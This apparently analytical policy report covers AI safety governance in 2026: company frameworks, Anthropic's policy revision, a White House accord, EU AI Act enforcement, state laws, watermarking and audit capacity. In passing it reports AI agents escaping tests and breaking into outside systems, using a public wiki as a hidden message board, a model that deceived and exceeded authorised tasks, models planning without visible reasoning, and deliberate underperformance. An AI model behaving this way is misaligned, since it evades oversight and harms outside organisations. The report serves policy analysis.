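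The latest ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, but each got a D−, largely because of the rules they face in China. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

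These grades depend on the graders, and several of the experts are well-known advocates of stricter controls. But Stelling and colleagues used a different method and also found wide variation and many vague commitments. The experts' most serious complaint was that companies had changed their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

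### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic's change drew the most attention because other companies had modelled their frameworks on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the original September 2023 version, Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model reached a new level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards, such as ASL-3, were ready.

In February 2026 the company replaced this with a two-part policy. The first part lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second lists measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which Anthropic promises only to work towards. The company moved protection against foreign governments stealing the weights to the second part and dropped the pledge to pause.

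Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, and a thorough laboratory trial takes so long that stronger models are out before it ends.
- Politicians have come to favour competitiveness and growth, and US federal action on safety has been slow.
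- One company may be unable to meet the hardest requirements alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition was also part of the reasoning. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Racing to the Precipice* describes the same problem, in which a leader who is too careful loses to someone less careful.

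Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger enormous costs. They disliked the revision at first but warmed to it after studying the details, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

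Many people had understood the policy differently. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If outsiders believed the pledge was firmer than it was, some of its value as a signal came from a misunderstanding.

The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals, grade its own progress, and report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. The risk reports must cover models used only internally if they add significant risk. Williams and Freund value the openness but point out that Anthropic still chooses the goals, judges the results and decides what to black out. The policy requires independent review of a report only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also argue that if competition is really the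 obstacle, the company should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping a burdensome promise have some merit, even though the company had an obvious interest in finding them. The old policy seems to have worked while its demands stayed manageable. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build its biological weapons filters and that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and some companies have since added similar filters. Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it threatened to become much more burdensome, as one would expect from the two-company example.

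### The White House accord of September 2026

Seven months later, after a run of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems, the companies made a new promise. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

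- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
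- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These terms address some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, particularly in governance. They are less vague than the promises of 2023, because anyone inside a company can check whether it has an auditor and a board committee. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, so the accord changes little for those practices.

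The accord creates no regulatory requirements. It leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn its measures into law, but Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

Monitoring fell largely to the companies' own auditors and boards. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

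The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These dates make it easy to see whether a company is late, but the quality of an audit is harder to judge. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and the accord sends the findings to the company's own board. In February, Anthropic had argued that broad outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it, and ten months is a short time for them to develop.

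Public checking, the third of Wang and colleagues' recommendations, is the weakest part of the arrangement. An earlier voluntary framework, agreed between the government and leading AI companies in August 2026, had the same weakness. The government kept the rulebook private, and smaller AI companies objected (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). It makes sense to keep ways of defeating a safeguard secret, but the public could learn whether an auditor found serious failures, and whether the company fixed them, without learning how to exploit them.

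### Companies that held back

The day before the signing, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. No law required OpenAI to do so, but Saachi Jain, a head of safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

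This is evidence against a strong version of the claim about adoption. OpenAI gave up a release it had already paid to develop, in a market where its rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and Moonshot AI accepted a lower hacking score for its model before publishing the weights.

But OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. Its agents had broken into outside systems, newspapers were investigating its safety record, and its president was about to sign a safety accord beside Trump. The company's losses also turned out to be limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have made the same decision without that pressure, or if the repair had taken a year instead of a few weeks.

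Companies also have more reason to prevent faults that harm their customers. Businesses pay for agents that do what they are told, so an agent that deceives its user or exceeds its instructions harms OpenAI's customers. In the two-company example, a company adds the safeguard unprompted if its own share of the harm is above 5, which may well be true for deceptive agents. OpenAI's decision is therefore weaker evidence about harms like sexualised images, where the victims are usually not the customers.

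Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could make safety decisions confidently, according to Basu. A listed company answers to more shareholders who want quick returns, so a delay could protect unpopular decisions. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and they will also want a return.

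### Shared limits between companies

By the summer of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each said they would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that these conditions were demanding, since several well-funded companies in both the United States and China would have to stop together on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and no one defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

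On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The limits would move over time, and companies could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

An agreement like this could remove the competitive half of the problem, because a careful company would no longer lose ground to less careful signatories. Companies also have a selfish reason to join, since losing control of a very powerful AI would harm them along with everyone else. The agreement would do much less for people whose photographs are altered by strangers, because their injuries do little harm to the companies.

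A limit on AI capabilities can only succeed if there is a way to measure them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Models with lower perplexity predict text better and also tend to be more capable at other things. The limit would presumably forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

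Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This training can teach a model to cheat. It can also make a model much better at writing software or running a business without making it much better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more powerful.

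Kaplan's objections are about the measure used, and several tests together might be harder to game. Companies would still need a way to verify each other's results and respond to developers who refused to join. An agreement between a few American companies would not stop a competitor elsewhere from using the time to catch up.

Publishing figures is risky if no agreement follows. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut more corners when they know exactly how close their rivals are than when they have to guess. Companies need that information to check each other's compliance, so they would have to reveal how close the race is before having any assurance that their rivals would slow down.

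## What does law add, and what does it need from technology?

An agreement between AI companies binds only those that sign it, and a signatory can leave when keeping its promises becomes expensive. A law also binds companies that would never have signed, and a regulator or court can penalise those that break it. But officials must first detect a breach, and with AI they often need technical tools to do so.

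### How law changes a company's choice

In the example of the two rival companies, each gained 4 units by leaving out a safeguard. Legislators can try to remove that advantage in several ways, each of which requires some kind of measurement.

| Legal method | What changes for the company | What someone must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct duty | Leaving the safeguard out risks a fine | Whether the safeguard is in place and works |
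| Disclosure | Customers, investors and staff can react to what the company reveals | Whether the disclosure is true and complete |
| Liability | The company pays for more of the harm it causes | Which product caused the harm, and how much |
| Condition of market access | The company earns nothing from the product until it qualifies | Whether the product passes an agreed test |
| Public purchasing | The safeguard helps to win government contracts | Whether a bid meets the terms of the contract |

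Requiring disclosure is the mildest method, because the company can still leave the safeguard out. It works only if people react strongly enough to what the company discloses. Someone who wants to make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph will not switch products because a company admits that its filters are weak.

Liability depends on tracing harm to its source. In the example, each company adds the safeguard only if it bears more than 5 of the 10 units of harm. It already bears 1, so courts would have to make it pay for more than 4 of the other 9. If victims identify the right company and win in a third of cases, it pays for 3 and leaves the safeguard out. If they do so in half, it pays for 4.5 and adds the safeguard. A mark that identifies which generator made an image doesn't block harmful images, but it could lead a company to add the safeguard by helping victims identify the right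 company more often.

New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let a court order a company to disclose evidence, and require it to presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The rules should help people injured by AI products, though they do not cover every kind of harm.

Making safeguards a condition of market access puts the most money at stake, but it also requires the best test. A regulator can refuse a medicine after a clinical trial for one disease, but no single trial covers everything people might do with a general-purpose model. A poor test could keep useful products off the market or lead regulators to approve dangerous ones.

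Governments can also attach conditions to the money they spend. The new American rules on synthetic DNA restrict where recipients of federal research money can buy it, but a supplier without such customers can ignore the rules.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act combines several of these methods. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

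The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out developers' basic duties. Every developer must document certain information about its model for the authorities and for companies that build products on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Act exempts many open-weight models from the documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk.

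"Systemic risk" here means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, which is narrower than its use earlier for harms from widespread adoption. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has four further duties:

- It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it fail.
- It must assess the systemic risks and reduce them.
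- It must report serious incidents "without undue delay".
- It must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

These duties do not specify how much testing or protection is enough. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sends the Commission a report on each new model, and in most cases brings in outside evaluators. The developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within 5 days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days.

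OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the Act. Meta has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. For signatories, a regulator can therefore now demand and question their frontier safety frameworks.

The Commission's AI Office does this work, and its powers become progressively more severe. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article on a German site about AI, sets them out:

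| Article of the Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model, or have independent experts test it, and demand the access they need |
| 93 | Order a company to obey its duties or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

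A company also risks a fine for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. This addresses a weakness of disclosure by giving companies a reason not to overstate their safeguards. Before ordering changes, the Commission usually holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how developers must give evaluators access and how the Commission chooses independent experts. Outside evaluators of American models have mostly had only the access developers chose to give them.

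### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received a request, mostly ones that were not already in informal contact with the office.

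In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company had filed an incident report under the Act, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Outsiders don't know when the company discovered the incident or when it reported it, so they can't judge whether the report came "without undue delay".

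A few days later, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October the Commission turned to the cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

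According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore used only the mildest of its powers against the two companies.

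The companies had chosen what to hand over, and when a regulator found it inadequate, the law let the regulator demand the rest through these requests. It is too early to tell whether this has made any model safer.

The break-ins also expose a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research. Lawyers who spoke to the press in October doubted that the Act covered the break-ins, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

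The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that a model connected to the internet was being tested in the real world, whatever its testers intended, and the company could reply that it meant the test to be closed. If the company won, developers might have fewer duties during the months when they understand their models least.

### California and New York

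Two American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
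|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same group |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same documents |
| When they report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

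A large developer has to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow it, but neither law requires a particular filter or test. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its plan or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risks. This makes it harder for a company to abandon a safety promise quietly.

But requiring companies to keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues had already found phrases such as "may consider" in companies' voluntary frameworks. Under SB 53, such wording is also legally safer, because a prosecutor can hardly prove that a company failed to consider something.

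California's fines are small compared with the EU's. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. A company that gains $50 million by releasing a model a month early might treat California's fine as a minor expense, although the bad publicity could cost it more.

California has an advantage over the EU because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, while the EU Act's coverage of internal use is disputed. But California defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

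### Marks that show how content was made

Most of these rules require a company to describe or manage its own risks. Provenance marking shows more directly how law and technology depend on each other. Few users would pay extra for a mark identifying their picture as artificial, so companies have little commercial reason to add one. A law can require marks, but it achieves little if they disappear before anyone sees them.

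A watermark hides a pattern in the content itself. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a method for text. Before the model writes each word, the software uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into a green group and a red group, then slightly favours the green ones. A reader sees nothing odd, but someone with the key can count the green words and calculate whether there are too many for chance.

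Suppose half of all words would be green by chance. A marked text of 200 words might contain 140 green ones instead of the expected 100. The chance of an unmarked text having that many is well under one in ten million. In a 20-word text with the same proportion, 14 words would be green. An unmarked text would have at least that many about 6% of the time, so short messages are hard to identify. If someone paraphrases the longer text and the count falls to 110, the chance of a coincidence rises to about 9%, and the count is only weak evidence that the text was marked.

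Image watermarks work on a similar principle but alter the pixels by amounts too small to see. Many survive when someone takes a screenshot of the image or shrinks the file. An attacker can often weaken them by adding noise to the picture and having another AI model redraw it.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. The main standard, C2PA, lets an image generator record which software made the picture and seal the record with a digital signature. The signature is tied to the picture's exact contents, so software can tell if someone has changed the picture or the record. But anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A picture without a record could therefore be a real photograph or an AI image whose record was removed.

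C2PA and SynthID, Google's watermark, have different weaknesses, so they work better together. According to Gao, OpenAI uses both. It has extended them to audio and plans to add other formats, including text, as standards mature.

Anyone can check a C2PA signature with free software, but with watermarks, access conflicts with security. If a watermark's owner lets everyone use its detector without limit, an attacker can keep altering an image until the detector stops recognising the watermark. If the owner keeps the detector private, journalists and social networks have to rely on the owner to check images for them.

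### From a legal duty to a visible label

In 2025, before the EU's marking duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University examined 50 of the most widely used AI image generators and found that only 38% marked their images adequately. Marking techniques already existed, so the finding supports the claim that companies leave safeguards unused when nothing rewards or compels them.

Article 50 of the AI Act now requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-made text, images, audio and video. The provider is whoever offers the system, so a small image app has to mark its pictures even if another company supplies the underlying model. Deployers must separately tell people when they publish a deepfake. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that companies that ignore these duties risk fines of up to €15 million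 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

By the end of July, more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to fulfil these duties, according to the European Commission. Under the first draft of the code, from December 2025, companies were to combine several kinds of mark because no single kind was sufficient. The number of signatories shows broad interest, but it isn't evidence that the companies' marks work.

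The duties began on 2 August 2026. Gao reports that deployers had no transition period. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, while newer systems had to comply from release. A repeat of the Maastricht study could therefore test the whole market only from this month.

Even a well-marked image or video may reach viewers without a label. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and only in the description. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that several large platforms had labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made posts it had put on them. Both tests came before the EU duty, but it might not have changed the results, because it falls on the companies that generate or publish content.

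Platforms are especially important because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. If that person posts a deceptive picture, the platform may be the only organisation able to read the hidden mark and tell everyone else.

A law that regulates only AI image generators can miss the largest loss of labels, which may happen on the platforms that show the images. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that generators mark 80% of AI images, 70% of those marks survive, and platforms read and display half of the surviving marks. Viewers then see a label on 28% of AI images. If every generator adds marks, the share rises only to 35%. If platforms instead display 90% of the surviving marks, it rises to about 50%.

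California has gone further by requiring large online platforms, from January 2027, to look for provenance data that follows established standards, let users see it, and avoid knowingly removing it where that is technically feasible. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, which is weaker than directly requiring platforms to check for every mark.

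### Rules that officials cannot check

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) describe this dependence more generally in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They define "technical AI governance" as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between rules, and provide ways to enforce them. They give watermarking as an example of a technique that became popular with policymakers before anyone knew whether it could do what policymakers wanted.

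The thresholds in the EU and American laws have a similar problem. Engineers estimate the computation used in the main stage of training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by 6. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

A regulator can do this sum only if it knows both figures, and many companies keep them secret. A developer could also leave a later stage of training out of its count. Officials could inspect invoices and records from data centres, but Reuel and colleagues say that reliably verifying what a group of chips has computed is an open problem. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the EU's strictest duties also rest on companies' own declarations, and the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing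 use and test results.

Human control over AI is even harder to measure. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a model can plan something harmful without writing it down, this monitoring will miss it, and a company could obey an order to monitor every conversation without knowing what its model was doing. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, and its scientific panel met on 9 October partly to discuss this. Officials could require more monitoring immediately, but that would not produce a reliable method.

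A rule can constrain a company even without a technical test. An employee may know that the company ignored a warning or falsified a result, even if no outside test would reveal it. The EU has opened a secure channel for reporting such misconduct, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report it. The threat of punishment can also deter managers from making false statements without constant checks, if they think a colleague might report them.

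Some questions are not technical. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying only on technical fixes for social problems, and they note that technical tools can be misused. For example, hardware that reports how people use powerful chips could help enforce a limit on AI training, but a government could also use it to spy on legitimate users.

### Paperwork and outdated techniques

One objection to detailed safety laws is that they can preserve bad methods. Advice that NIST published in 2003 encouraged organisations to require complicated passwords and frequent changes. People chose predictable passwords and added a number at each change. NIST dropped the advice in 2017, but the payment card industry's security standard required a new password every 90 days for years afterwards. A law that specified one watermarking method could have the same effect, and companies would have less reason to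 pay for a better one.

Another objection is that companies learn to produce the right documents without changing much else. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits, so the rule had produced little even of the required paperwork. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether it applied to their tools.

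A common reply is that the law should require a result and let companies choose the method. The marking rule in Article 50 comes fairly close, since it requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". A regulator could turn those words into a test, for example by requiring a detector to recognise 95% of a company's images after ordinary cropping and compression, with very few false alarms on real photographs. A company could then replace its watermark without waiting for a new law, and the regulator could raise the standard as techniques improved.

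Such a rule makes good measurement more important. Someone has to choose the test images, decide which edits are ordinary, and update the test when attackers change their methods. If the test stays the same for years, companies may build marks that pass it but fail elsewhere. A company can also use the words "technically feasible" to argue that a better mark is impossible, so officials need their own engineers to judge whether that is true.

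Results are a poor guide to whether safeguards against rare disasters work. A regulator cannot wait to count biological attacks before deciding whether a filter is good enough, so it has to rely partly on required tests, access controls and records. These can become empty routines, but they can also reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic, for example, discovered its break-ins only by searching the records of past tests. Without those records, even an investigator with every power in the AI Act would have had much less to examine.

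## Do public bodies have the people, money and access to check safeguards?

A legal power to demand records is of little use to a regulator without staff who can interpret them. To check whether a developer's filter against biological weapons works, a public body needs people, money and access, and a shortage of any one can undermine the check.

| What the body needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
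| Skilled testers, including biologists | Weak attacks fail, so the filter looks better than it is |
| Computing power | The team tries too few attacks to find rare failures |
| Access to the model with the filter on and off | Nobody can tell whether the filter or the model itself stopped an attack |
| The company's records | Testers cannot see whether staff act on the filter's warnings |
| Time before release | The public is already using the model when the results arrive |
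| Secure facilities | The company has good reason to withhold dangerous or valuable material |
| Authority to act | The company can ignore a bad result |

### What a test can establish

Most outside testers use a model as a customer would, by sending it requests and reading the answers (black-box access). A single successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but it takes many failed attacks to show that it rarely does. If testers try 300 randomly chosen harmful requests and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests would succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need to try about 30,000 requests without a success. Even then, the result would not apply to types of attack they had not tried.

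If the company lets testers switch the filter off, they can measure what an attacker could do after getting past it or stealing the model's weights. With some of the company's logs and internal documents (grey-box access), they can repeat its tests and find out whether it published only the favourable results. They can also check that customers are getting the same model that was tested. Full access to the weights (white-box access) lets them fine-tune the model and look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

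But even white-box access to a model would not have revealed the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, because the evidence was in the company's records.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate test can still be misleading about a company's overall safety. The auditor may examine the safest product while a riskier model runs inside the company. Engineers may loosen a filter after the test, or connect a safe chatbot to tools that make it dangerous. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored model weights badly. The paper therefore proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can judge how much an audit could have missed.

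| Level | Typical access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks of black-box tests, with filters on and off, and a few documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic failures of safeguards | Differences between written policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months of grey-box tests, with logs and staff interviews | Careless work and selective reporting | Problems in systems they did not sample | $1 million or more |
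| 3 | Years of white-box access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

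Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They thought level 1 was achievable immediately and level 2 by mid-2026 with enough investment. They thought level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 was not yet feasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers near the frontier and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

### Three public bodies

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its annual budget is $10 million, about one eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November.

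CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute, NIST, is now also CAISSI's acting director. By August, CAISSI had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why.

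AISI is much better off. In 2025 its recruitment pages listed more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. That budget is nearly $90 million at recent exchange rates, a little more than the Associated Press comparison implies. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million, or 16 years of CAISSI's present budget. The Treasury's announcement does not specify the period the money covers, but over three years it would add £40 million a year.

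The EU's AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers of the three. But its evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 the office sought contractors to provide about €9 million of technical help in assessing models.

| | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | £66 million a year in 2025, with another £120 million promised | Part of the European Commission's budget |
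| Staff | No permanent head | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Power over developers | None, since reviews are voluntary | None, since it is a research organisation | Can demand information, order a recall and seek fines |
| Access to closed models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement or by order |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Science ministry | European Commission |
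| Publication | Has stopped publishing test reports | Publishes research and some test results | Would not say when OpenAI reported the incident in Graz |

Brundage and colleagues report that voluntary access let AISI and the American centre find problems in models before release, and that the developers fixed them. Some companies have let government testers read a model's reasoning and internal documents, which most outside evaluators never see. AISI can test open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, without asking permission. But it depends on each company's goodwill to test closed models, and a company that expects a bad result can offer less time or access.

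The EU has the reverse problem. It has 36 evaluators, about one for each of the more than 30 companies that received requests for information in August. If they worked in teams of six, took four months per audit and did nothing else, they could finish 18 audits a year. But OpenAI alone had three versions of its flagship model out or close to release between September and November. The unit can call on outside experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency, but someone inside the office still has to judge their work.

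The developers have far more money than any of these bodies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024, 500 times CAISSI's annual budget. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a single security programme, cost more than ten times that budget.

A public body does not need to match this, because testing a model costs much less than building it. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of nine leading companies would cost about $9 million a year. CAISSI's budget would just cover that, leaving almost nothing for developing better tests or examining new models between audits. The budget is far too small for continuous checks of the whole industry. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

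### Closeness to political leaders

Officials recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others hope the arrangement will give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Britain offers some support for the hopeful view that public bodies can check safeguards. On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham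 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of the research organisation's letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. At the same session, he set out four principles, including that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Byrne (2026), one of the MPs who questioned him, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

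The government had announced the new money five weeks before the letter, so the letter did not bring it. Break-ins by AI models during tests had already increased the pressure for action, so AISI might have received the money even if it had been less close to ministers. Burnham's principles started a discussion before Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but gave AISI no new powers.

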